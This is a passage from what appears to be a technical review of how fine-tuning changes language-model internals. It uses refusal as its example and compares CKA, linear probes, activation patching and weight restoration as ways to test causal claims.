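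Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to similar accuracy on a new task using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. They measured similarity to the base model with CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. On Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models also lost more of their earlier abilities.

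The change in activations may not have caused the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several possible predictors of forgetting on a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. The distance that activations moved explained 52 to 55 per cent of the variance in forgetting. The KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's output probabilities moved on the new task, explained 96 per cent. For the same amount of activation change, the amount of forgetting also differed between training methods. This test did not include CKNNA, but it gives good reason to doubt that a similarity score alone can explain what a model forgets.

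The choice of inputs may explain some of the weak correlations. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a model on seven tasks in sequence and measured how far its activations on each earlier task's inputs moved after it had learned that task. This movement had a rank correlation of 0.85 with forgetting, and 0.71 when Wu repeated the test on Llama-3-8B. Movement on general maths and code did not track forgetting in this way.

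### Do the last layers really change most?

Many other comparisons have found the same pattern. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, across four models. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA was lowest at the third-to-last layer, and the results were almost identical across three fine-tuning seeds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders instead of CKA. These break activations into many separate features, and the largest change in any feature rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27.

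Some of this could happen even if fine-tuning altered every layer equally. A change in one layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose that fine-tuning adds an unrelated random change at every layer, with 1 per cent of the stream's variance each time, and that the base model's stream has the same variance at every layer and in every direction. With many prompts, CKA after $L$ layers is

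$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{1+0.01L}$$

The score falls from 0.99 after the first layer to 0.93 after the eighth and 0.76 after the 32nd, although no layer changed more than any other. However, the stream often grows as layers add to it. If its variance grew in proportion to $L$, the changes would keep the same relative size and CKA would stay at 0.99 at every layer. Accumulation lowers the later scores only if the changes build up faster than the stream grows.

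Activations in later layers can also change even when those layers aren't trained. In one of Wu's experiments, training altered only a table of stored vectors that a 48-layer model reads at its second layer. The model's activations still changed by 26 per cent of their original size on general maths text and by 15 per cent on code.

Wu separates the two sources of change with an exact formula. Let $F$ be a layer in the base model and $F'$ the same layer after fine-tuning. If the layer receives $x$ in the base model and $x+e$ in the fine-tuned model, the difference between their outputs is

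$$F'(x+e)-F(x)=\underbrace{F'(x)-F(x)}_{\text{created in this layer}}+\underbrace{F'(x+e)-F'(x)}_{\text{carried in from earlier layers}}$$

An analyst can calculate the first term by feeding the base model's activations into the fine-tuned layer. Subtracting one layer's CKA score from the next layer's does not give the same information, because a layer can amplify, shrink or cancel a change it receives.

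Accumulation is unlikely to explain the translation results by itself, because CKA for text in the Indian languages fell from 0.86 to 0.21 in one layer, while for English it fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The last layer probably changes heavily when a model learns to write a new language because that layer prepares the choice of the next token. A result from robot control also suggests that the form of the output matters. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compared models that produced movements as tokens with models that produced them as continuous numbers. Their average activations at layer 31 had cosine similarities of 0.917 to 0.938. Models with the same output format but different training tasks were more similar, at 0.973 to 0.992.

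Merchant and colleagues suggested another possible cause. The training signal may weaken as it travels back from the output, so layers near the output change most. Zhou and Srikumar say their analysis does not show why the higher layers change more.

The pattern can also look different with a suitable baseline. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* compared two ways of training a 22-layer model on French medical text. One trained it only to fill in masked words, while the other included a stage of predicting the next word. Over the whole model, the average 1 − CKA between the two versions was 0.565, not much more than the 0.497 between two seeds of the same method. But in layers 0 to 7, the difference between methods was more than nine times the difference between seeds. Most of the seed noise must therefore have been in the later layers, where the training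 method made little difference beyond that noise.

The next-word stage improved performance on medical tasks by 2.8 points. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during that stage removed the gain, while freezing layers 8 to 14 preserved it, so the gain depended on training the early layers. In *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), adding a second training objective increased the change most in the middle layers, by a factor of 1.64, compared with 1.38 in the early layers and 1.18 in the late layers.

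A layer that changes a lot may not be essential either. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) found that fine-tuned models can sometimes do without their last layers, even with no further training. The results from MNLI and the merged translation models do suggest that changes in late layers can matter for behaviour, but those conclusions depend on interventions. The similarity scores alone would not have been enough to support them.

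### Reading CKA and probes together

CKA and probes can give different answers about which layer fine-tuning changed most. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), reinforcement learning changed a model's activations more in deeper layers, and their cosine similarity to the base model's fell from 0.987 at layer 1 to 0.489 at layer 28. But the direction that separated reasoning from memorisation changed most at around layer 15 and partly recovered afterwards.

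Combining the two measures narrows the possible explanations, but several remain. The table below applies to the model trained to refuse, at one layer and token position. CKA is "high" if it is about as high as the CKA between repeated fine-tuning runs. The harmfulness probe is retrained on the fine-tuned model, and its accuracy counts as changed if it differs from the base model's by more than it varies between repeated runs. With a transferred probe, a rotation of the activations could also lower accuracy in the second and fourth rows.

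| CKA | Probe accuracy | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unchanged | This layer works as before, and a later MLP block now turns the same harmfulness signal into a refusal. | Fine-tuning shifted every prompt's activations equally towards refusal. |
| High | Changed | Fine-tuning strengthened a low-variance harmfulness signal, and later layers use it to refuse. | The probe has found a new low-variance pattern that follows the wording of harmful prompts, but no later layer uses it. |
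| Low | Unchanged | The model learned a new answer style, which changed high-variance directions and left the refusal pathway alone. | Harmful prompts moved together at right angles to the probe's direction, and later layers now refuse in response to that movement. |
| Low | Changed | The model reorganised how it represents harmful requests, and the new representation produces the refusals. | Changes from earlier layers altered both scores here, while the refusals come from a pathway at another token position. |

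## Why neither measure shows what drives behaviour

Every combination of CKA and probe results fits at least two explanations of the new refusals. More prompts or better estimators would not change that, because a model's behaviour depends on what its later layers do with the activations, and neither calculation includes those layers.

### What the formulas leave out

Let $X$ and $Y$ again be the base and fine-tuned models' representations at one layer, with rows $x_i$ and $y_i$ for prompt $i$. Let $g$ be everything the base model computes after that layer, and $g'$ the same part of the fine-tuned model. If each row holds the activations at every token position, the behavioural metric for prompt $i$ is $g(x_i)$ in the base model and $g'(y_i)$ in the fine-tuned model.

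The formula for CKA contains $X$ and $Y$ but neither $g$, $g'$ nor the metric. If the later layers were swapped for completely different ones, the score would be the same. The claim that the change at this layer produced the refusals concerns another quantity:

$$g'(y_i) - g'(x_i)$$

The effect of the fine-tuned activations is the change in the metric when the fine-tuned model's later layers receive them instead of the base model's activations. $X$ and $Y$ alone are not enough to calculate this effect, which also requires running those layers on $x_i$.

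A linear probe solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \ell(w\cdot x_i+b,\ z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the prompt's label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The later layers are missing here too. Belinkov traces the problem to the two separate steps of training. The model learns its task first, and the probe then learns from the model's activations without any reference to that task.

A probe trained with the model's own refusals as labels reflects the later layers only indirectly. It learns which outputs accompanied the activations that occurred, but not what the later layers would do with altered activations.

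If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are exactly equal at every position, we can conclude from observation alone that the later layers cause any difference between the two models' outputs. A CKA of 1 does not justify this conclusion, because $x_i$ and $y_i$ could still differ by a rotation, a rescaling or a uniform shift.

### Adding an output to the four-prompt example

The base representation in the four-prompt example has two columns, $3a$ and $b$. The pattern $a$ separates the English prompts (1 and 2) from the French ones (3 and 4), and $b$ separates the harmful prompts (1 and 3) from the harmless ones (2 and 4).

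Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever one particular column is positive, and fine-tuning does not change these layers. A network that uses the second column refuses harmful prompts, while one that uses the first refuses all English prompts, harmful or not. The table shows how the two changes from the earlier CKA calculations affect each network.

| Change made by fine-tuning | CKA | Can a linear probe separate harmful from harmless? | Refused if the output reads column 2 | Refused if the output reads column 1 |
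|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| $b$ becomes $c$ | 0.988 | No | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| $3a$ becomes $3c$ | 0.012 | Yes | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 |

In the network that reads column 2, the change that scores 0.988 makes the network answer the harmful French prompt and refuse the harmless one. The change that scores 0.012 doesn't affect which prompts it refuses. In the network that reads column 1, the effects of the two changes are swapped.

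Both networks have the same activations, so their CKA scores and probe results match in every row. Their behaviour differs, so no rule based only on those measurements could predict it for both.

Harmfulness is perfectly decodable in the unmodified network that reads column 1, but it doesn't affect that network's refusals, which would stay the same if column 2 were set to −1 for every prompt. The same intervention would stop all refusals in the network that reads column 2.

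Fine-tuning could also keep both columns the same but change which one the later layers use. CKA at this layer would be 1 and every probe would work exactly as before, but the model would switch from refusing English prompts to refusing harmful ones. Weng and colleagues found a milder version of this in their pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

A probe trained to predict refusal would not show what drives behaviour either. Suppose the analyst has only prompt 1, which is harmful and in English, and prompt 4, which is harmless and in French. Both networks refuse prompt 1 and answer prompt 4. The difference between the two activation vectors is (6, 2), so a difference-of-means probe gives language three times as much weight as harmfulness, even in the network whose output does not depend on language.

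### Three explanations for a successful probe

Suppose that a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts in the model trained to refuse. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The model uses harmfulness. Later layers respond to it by refusing.
- Harmfulness is a by-product. It may be left over from pretraining, with no effect on refusal.
- Harmfulness accompanies something else that the model uses, such as alarming wording. The probe may be reading the wording too.

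Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how easily by-products arise. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks trained only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to tell past from present, and did the same for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

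The table gives the probes' accuracy on a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Property | Varied during training | Held constant during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In all four types of network tested, holding a property constant never lowered the probes' accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between the training and test sets.

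Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the recurrent network started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, probing accuracy for tense was 61.4 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent when it started from pretrained ones. A fine-tuned language model starts with far more than pretrained word vectors, so a probe may well succeed on it because of something the base model learned for another purpose.

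In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information but did the task equally well. If the pattern holds for language models, their thousands of columns leave plenty of room for information that a task doesn't need.

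In these experiments, training gave the networks no reason to use the property, but the property may still have affected the output. Ravichander and colleagues also tried to suppress a property with adversarial training to see whether task performance would fall, but they could not remove the property completely.

### When the probe reads something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied probes that respond to a correlated property. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The second sentence in each training example contained no negation words such as "no" or "never", so the model could not learn to rely on such words. They then trained linear probes to detect negation.

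The probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent when negation and contradiction were unrelated in its data, which suggests that the activations carried no linearly decodable information about negation. Accuracy rose as the two labels agreed more often, because the probe was detecting contradiction, which the model did represent. An analyst would have concluded from the higher accuracy that the model represented negation.

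By contrast, tense stayed decodable after training that held it constant. The studies used different models, properties and probes, so it is hard to say why one property stayed decodable and the other apparently did not. In both cases, though, an accurate probe was not evidence that the model used the property.

A probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough to predict the property. Kumar and colleagues proved this for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable, nothing penalises large weights, and training continues long enough.

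Two features are enough to see why. Let $p$ represent harmfulness and $q$ alarming wording. Suppose that $p$ is ±1 for the prompts that are hardest to classify and ±3 for the others, with a positive sign for harmful prompts. Let $q$ be ±1, with the same sign as $p$ for the hard prompts and the opposite sign for the others. A probe that uses only $p$ classifies every prompt correctly, and the nearest prompts are 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights $p$ and $q$ equally also classifies every prompt correctly, but with larger distances:

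$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt2}=1.41\ \text{(hard prompts)},\qquad \frac{3-1}{\sqrt2}=1.41\ \text{(other prompts)}$$

The max-margin probe therefore points halfway between the directions for harmfulness and alarming wording, even though the wording adds nothing to the probe's accuracy and has the wrong sign for every easy prompt. Deleting the probe's direction from the activations would remove part of both features.

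A practical check is to edit the inputs so that the property changes but the context that usually accompanies it does not. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, did this for grammatical gender in Spanish. They changed a noun's gender and every word that had to agree with it, so "el programador talentoso" became "la programadora talentosa", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Probes that predicted gender from the representation of a whole sentence were over 90 per cent accurate on the original data. With the edited sentences added, their accuracy was only around 60 per cent. Much of their original accuracy must have come from context that usually goes with one gender, such as a sentence about giving birth.

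XSTest's pairs of safe and unsafe prompts serve a similar purpose for refusal, and a probe that separates them is unlikely to be relying on alarming words alone. But editing inputs in this way tests only what affects the activations, not whether those activations affect the refusals.

### Pearl's levels applied to refusal

In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers who study the inside of language models should state their claims in the language of causal inference. They use refusal as an example to explain Pearl's three levels of causation.

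At the level of association, the question is whether activations $h$ help to predict refusal:

$$p(\text{refusal}\mid h)\neq p(\text{refusal})$$

A successful probe is evidence that refusal can be decoded from the layer's activations, but not that the layer computes refusal, because a concept in earlier layers could affect both those activations and the model's refusals.

At the level of intervention, the analyst sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run. Pearl's "do" notation distinguishes this from merely observing that value:

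$$p(\text{refusal}\mid \mathrm{do}(h:=\tilde h))$$

If changing a layer's activations changes the refusal rate, those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may also contribute to refusal, and the effect may disappear with a new kind of jailbreak.

Counterfactual questions are about a single case. For example, after a jailbreak gets a model to answer a harmful prompt, an analyst might ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer may not hold for other prompts.

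Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing activations is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, because the analyst also needs a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for raw activations. The analyst knows the prompt and all the weights, and without random sampling the same prompt always gives the same output. The analyst can therefore answer a counterfactual question by rerunning the prompt with one activation changed, as long as they specify whether later components may respond to the change.

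The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. To determine whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, an analyst has to know which activations represent harmfulness, and a probe's accuracy cannot establish this.

### What common claims require

Joshi and colleagues also examined the wording of findings in 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, compared 186 claims from these papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 per cent of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Leaving out cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" reduced the figure to 47 per cent. When seven language models applied the same rules through a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent.

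The survey's results depend heavily on how words like "encodes" are classified. Its rules treat "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, so a probe result reported in those words counts as two levels too strong. The checklist at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The survey is therefore better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of the field's claims are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues themselves warn against concluding the latter.

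The next table applies the three levels to sentences of the kind that appear in papers on fine-tuning.

| Sentence | Level | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmfulness is linearly decodable at layer 12." | Association | Probe accuracy above chance on held-out prompts, with controls for wording |
| "Layer 30 changed most." | Association | Debiased CKA or another stated measure, compared with repeated fine-tuning runs |
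| "Layer 12 encodes harmfulness." | Depends on the meaning | A probe, if "encodes" means "makes decodable"; an intervention on the signal, if it means that the model uses it |
| "Layer 12 mediates refusal." | Intervention | A change in the refusal metric when the analyst replaces layer 12's activations |
| "Fine-tuning added refusals by changing layer 20." | Intervention | An effect on refusals from moving layer 20's change between the models, or from repeating the training with layer 20 frozen |
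| "This is the refusal circuit." | Counterfactual | Proof that the circuit can produce refusals, that removing it stops them, and that no other pathway does the same |
| "The model refused this prompt because it recognised harm." | Counterfactual | A rerun of the same prompt with only the harmfulness signal changed, and grounds for taking that signal to represent harm |
| "The probe will flag harmful requests in use." | Association | Detection and false-alarm rates on new prompts like those that users send |

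### Where prediction is enough

Some useful claims need no causal evidence, as the table's last row shows. A company that wants to flag harmful requests needs a probe that predicts harm reliably, and it matters little whether the model uses the same signal. Sharkey and colleagues accept correlation for such purposes if it holds on the data the probe will be used on. They also warn that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily pick up a spurious correlation, so it needs testing on data unlike its training set. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Kramár and colleagues on probes in production monitoring as an example of careful wording, because they report how well the probes perform without making claims about mechanism.

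Further training can break the correlation, and whether the model uses the signal affects how likely this is. In the four-prompt network that reads only column 1, a small change to column 2 doesn't affect the output, and so doesn't affect the training loss. Training could therefore replace the harmfulness pattern $b$ with $c$ as a side effect of some other change. A probe for harmfulness would then fail even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

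If the output depends on column 2, the same replacement disrupts the refusals, so training that rewards correct refusals will tend to prevent it. This protection is only partial, because the signal could move to another direction while the later layers adapt to the change. The behaviour would then stay the same, but the old probe would no longer work.

A probe's usefulness after fine-tuning also depends on what it is meant to predict. Fine-tuning can change whether the model refuses a request, but not whether the request is harmful. In the study of harmless fine-tuning described earlier, the old probe would still have been useful for flagging harmful requests, but it would have predicted refusals less well because harmful requests no longer led to refusal as reliably.

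A company that relies on a probe should therefore retest it after every update, at the threshold it uses in practice. Skipping this test seems risky, given the losses Duan found after LoRA training. The test prompts should include harmful requests in mild wording and harmless requests in alarming wording, since an update may change how often users send such prompts or how the model represents them.

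The other main defence of CKA and probes is that they take little compute and can help researchers choose where to intervene. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to form hypotheses about which components matter, which are then tested. In a model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP block, replacing the output of each of the 1,056 components separately on 500 prompts takes 528,000 runs. Recording the activations of both models on those prompts takes 1,000 runs, and a shortlist of 50 components would reduce the interventions to 25,000 runs.

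The saving is worthwhile only if the shortlist contains the components that matter. Belinkov's review gives mixed evidence on this. One study it covers found that models' predictions were more likely to follow properties that were easier to extract. Another, which randomised the weights of particular layers, found a mismatch between the features on which probes did well and those that mattered during fine-tuning.

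In the four-prompt example, a shortlist ranked by how far each change lowers CKA would put the replacement of $3a$ first, even when the output depends only on column 2. Subtracting the average of each matched pair of prompts makes this mistake less likely. The analyst should also intervene on randomly chosen components outside the shortlist. If they affect refusals as much as the shortlisted ones do, the ranking has not helped.

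Further training may make the shortlist of components out of date. It could leave the harmfulness signal in place but change which later components respond to it, so the analyst should rank the components again and repeat at least some of the interventions on the updated model.

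## Testing a pathway by patching, restoring or freezing parts of the model

To test whether the shortlisted components produce the new refusals, the analyst needs to intervene on them. The analyst can overwrite a component's activations while the model runs, restore its weights from before fine-tuning, or repeat the fine-tuning with that component frozen. These methods test different things and can give different results for the same component.

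### Planning the experiment

A causal claim about refusal needs five decisions, preferably made before the first run:

1. Fix the behavioural metric and the inputs. An example is the refusal logits minus the compliance logits on 200 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.
2. Name the pathway precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "The MLP block in layer 20 turns a harmfulness signal at the last token into refusal" is testable, while "layer 20 matters" is too vague.
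3. Choose the intervention, including what will replace the original activations or weights.
4. Run the same intervention on random sets of components that match the pathway in number, type and approximate depth. The pathway's effect should exceed nearly all of theirs.
5. Repeat the test on new prompts that played no part in choosing the pathway, including some on other topics.

The last step matters because, according to Joshi and colleagues, some ablations suppressed a behaviour on the test set but involved circuits that proved brittle on other data.

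An analyst searching for a pathway usually changes one component at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends confirming a pathway by changing everything outside it at once and checking that the behaviour persists.

### Activation patching and two refinements

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model, the donor run, into another, the recipient run. The donor prompt could be "How can I kill a person?" and the recipient prompt "How can I kill a Python process?". The analyst saves an MLP block's output at the last token of the donor prompt, runs the recipient prompt with that output in place of the block's own, and measures the refusal metric $m$. *Test, then Route* (2026) scores such a patch by how far it moves the recipient towards the donor:

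$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it reproduced the donor's result.

Copying an activation from a refused prompt into an answered one tests whether the activation is enough to produce refusal, while copying in the other direction tests whether refusal depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If a model refuses only when components A and B are both active, adding A alone does nothing, but removing A stops the refusal. If either component is enough, adding A produces a refusal, but removing A does nothing because B is still there.

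An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation. Path patching sends the change to only one chosen component and leaves the original value in place for the rest. Suppose an attention head affects refusal and the MLP block in layer 20 reads its output. The head might act entirely through that block, or it might also raise the refusal logits directly. Ordinary patching of the head gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them, because sending the change only to the MLP block reproduces the full effect in the first case but not in the second.

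Attribution patching is a fast approximation for large models. It uses the gradient of the metric with respect to the component's activation $a$, calculated in the recipient run:

$$m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}\;\approx\;(a_{\text{donor}}-a_{\text{recipient}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so 500 pairs of prompts require 1,000 forward runs and 500 backward passes, instead of a separate run for every component and prompt.

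The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations. If a later unit outputs $\max(0,a)$, and the patch moves $a$ from −1 to 3, the output rises by 3. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Attribution patching is therefore best for choosing which activations to test with real patches.

### Patching between the base and fine-tuned models

*Weight Patching* (2026) defines cross-model patching as inserting a specialised model's activations into the base model's run on a fixed input. Because both models run on the same input, all the differences between their runs come from fine-tuning.

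The original and fine-tuned models share the same axes, so the analyst can copy activations between them without conversion. Activations from separately trained models have to be converted first. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation on translated sentences, then used it to patch activations from an English model into a German one. The German model switched to the English model's answer on most of the factual completions they tested.

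Let $m_B$ and $m_F$ be the average metric in the base and fine-tuned models. Let $m_{B\leftarrow F}$ be the base model's average after it receives a component's fine-tuned activation, and $m_{F\leftarrow B}$ the fine-tuned model's average after the reverse patch. Two shares describe the component's effect:

$$\text{share gained}=\frac{m_{B\leftarrow F}-m_B}{m_F-m_B},\qquad \text{share lost}=\frac{m_F-m_{F\leftarrow B}}{m_F-m_B}$$

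In the invented example at the start, replacing the MLP block undid 2.2 of the 5.5 points, so its share lost was 2.2/5.5 = 0.4. It makes sense to average the metric over prompts before dividing, because the ratio becomes unstable on any prompt where the two models score almost the same.

Suppose the base model scores 0.5 and the fine-tuned model scores 3.5, a difference of 3.0. If the patched base model scores 2.0, the share gained is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5. If the patched fine-tuned model scores 2.9, the share lost is only 0.6/3.0, or 0.2.

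| Source of the component's activation | Rest of the model is base | Rest of the model is fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Redundancy can explain the gap. Fine-tuning may have created a second route to refusal that has much of the same effect as the component. The base model lacks that route, so adding the component's fine-tuned activation raises the score by 1.5. In the fine-tuned model, removing the component's change lowers the score by only 0.6, to 2.9, because the second route remains. The component's change alone adds 1.5 and all the other changes alone add 2.4, but together they add 3.0 rather than their sum, 3.9.

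For this reason, the shares do not split refusal into separate contributions from each component. The same component accounts for half the difference if the analyst adds it first and a fifth if it comes last. The shares gained by several components can add up to more than 1. The opposite pattern, a small gain and a large loss, suggests that the component works only together with other changes.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found several of these patterns in practice. They used LoRA to train three models of up to eight billion weights on 12 behaviours, then swapped the key-value cache between each model and its fine-tuned version. The cache stores the information about earlier tokens that attention heads at later positions can read. Swapping it tests whether a behaviour comes from the way the model processed the preceding text.

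| Share gained | Share lost | Likely explanation | Example from Loos and Eberle |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The cache carries the change | Always answering in German; refusing harmless prompts |
| High | Low | The cache and the new weights are each enough | Step-by-step reasoning in a Llama model |
| Low | High | The behaviour needs both together | Harmful advice in a Qwen model, when the patch omitted the last prompt token |
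| Low | Low | The new weights act mainly while writing the answer | Extracting records as JSON, when the patch covered only the prompt |

Refusal was in the first row, but these models had learned to refuse all harmless prompts, which is simpler than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Higher learning rates or full fine-tuning moved behaviours such as answering in German towards the redundant pattern in the second row. Results from a LoRA model may therefore not hold for a fully fine-tuned model trained on the same examples.

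A patch can also appear to work because it damages the model. In the earlier logit example, the base model scored −3.0 and the fine-tuned model +2.5. A patch that made every token equally likely would raise the base model's score to 0, giving a share gained of 55 per cent, without producing any tendency to refuse. *Test, then Route* guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers keep a combined probability of at least 0.30. Reading full responses also helps to detect damage. In one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, giving the fine-tuned models the base cache throughout the response caused repetition loops in 17 to 41 per cent of responses, so this breakdown accounted for some of the lost behaviour.

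### Why a late residual-stream patch proves little

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) points out that replacing the recipient's residual stream with the donor's after a given layer, at every token position and throughout generation, is equivalent to running the donor's lower layers with the recipient's upper layers.

Suppose fine-tuning changed only layer 5 of a 32-layer model. If the analyst puts the fine-tuned stream after layer 5 into the base model, the output matches the fine-tuned model's exactly, because the remaining layers are the same in both models. The same is true after layer 10, 20 or 31, so both shares are 1 at all of these layers. An analyst who tested only layer 31 could mistakenly conclude that refusal came from there.

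*Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's hidden states between a base model and a preference-tuned one and interprets the effect as the causal contribution of that layer's activations. That interpretation is reasonable, but the activations also carry the effects of earlier layers. To test what the layer itself adds, the analyst has to patch the output of its attention heads or MLP block, and even that output depends partly on changes to the input these components receive.

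Sharma and Trivedi note that if patching base activations into a fine-tuned model at layer $l$ restores the base model's behaviour, the relevant change may lie in the first $l$ layers. Later layers may also have changed but be unable to override the base activations. When they patched in both directions, some behaviours switched at similar depths, but installing others took many more fine-tuned layers than removing them.

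Patching only some token positions can show which positions a change in behaviour depends on. Laubrock used this method to trace the change in authorship judgements to the positions after the text. In Apertus, one of the two models, $d'$ (here a measure of how well the answers separated human-written from AI-written texts, with 0 as chance) fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Patching in the base model's activations for the question at layer 16 of 32 raised $d'$ to 0.41, while patching in those for the text left it at −0.11.

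The text's activations could still matter at earlier layers, because by layer 16 the activations for the question already contain information from the fine-tuned model's version of the text. In a sweep across layers, patching in the base model's activations for the text restored 30 to 64 per cent of the difference at layers 4 to 12, but none from layer 14 onwards.

### One circuit before and after fine-tuning

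In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning builds a new pathway or improves an old one. In their entity-tracking task, the model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to name the contents of one box. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, two of which had become much better at the task after training on arithmetic.

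Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task. They worked backwards from the answer, first finding the attention heads that affected it directly, then the heads that fed those, and so on. This gave four groups totalling 90 heads, which they reduced to 72 by removing those that contributed little. They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with average values and leaving all the MLP blocks in place.

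| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model's accuracy | 72-head circuit | Random circuits of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The circuit from the base model preserved at least 88 per cent of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is good evidence that the old pathway survived fine-tuning. But the random circuits were a weak control. They scored well below the 14 per cent expected from guessing, so ablating the other heads had evidently stopped the models from giving sensible answers. Replacing only part of the circuit with random heads would have been a harder test.

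The two arithmetic models also used more heads. Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in each and found circuits of 175 heads. Goat-7B's circuit included 54 of the original 72 heads. When run in the base model, this circuit reached 77 per cent accuracy. That was higher than the whole base model's accuracy, perhaps because the ablation removed heads that worked against the right answer. The result suggests that at least some of the extra heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning.

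To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model patching. They put the outputs of different groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching in the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned level (a share gained of about 1). Patching in the heads that pass on the object's position also raised it substantially.

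The name-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect better information from earlier heads. The result shows that the improvement passes through the name-fetching heads, but their own weights may not have changed much. Prakash and colleagues report patches only from the fine-tuned models into the base model, so we don't know how much of the improvement would be lost without these heads' new outputs. The arithmetic models might have kept much of their advantage.

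### Restoring old weights

Weight restoration tests whether fine-tuning's changes to a layer's own weights matter. The analyst resets one layer of the fine-tuned model to its base weights and leaves the other layers unchanged. In a LoRA model, this means setting the product $BA$ to zero in that layer. The reverse experiment puts one layer's fine-tuned weights into the base model, and the same two shares apply.

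In Wu's formula, fine-tuning changes the layer from $F$ to $F'$ and its input from $x$ to $x+e$. The last column uses an invented example where $F(x)=2x$, $F'(x)=2.5x$, and $x=e=1$.

| Treatment of the fine-tuned model | The layer's output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $F'(x+e)$ | 5 |
| Restore the layer's base weights | $F(x+e)$ | 4 |
| Patch in the layer's base output | $F(x)$ | 2 |

Restoring a layer's weights removes only the change made by that layer, while patching its output also removes the change carried in from earlier layers. If LoRA trained only the attention weights, restoring an MLP block's weights does nothing, because they never changed. Patching the block's output could still stop the refusals if the block was responding to an altered attention head.

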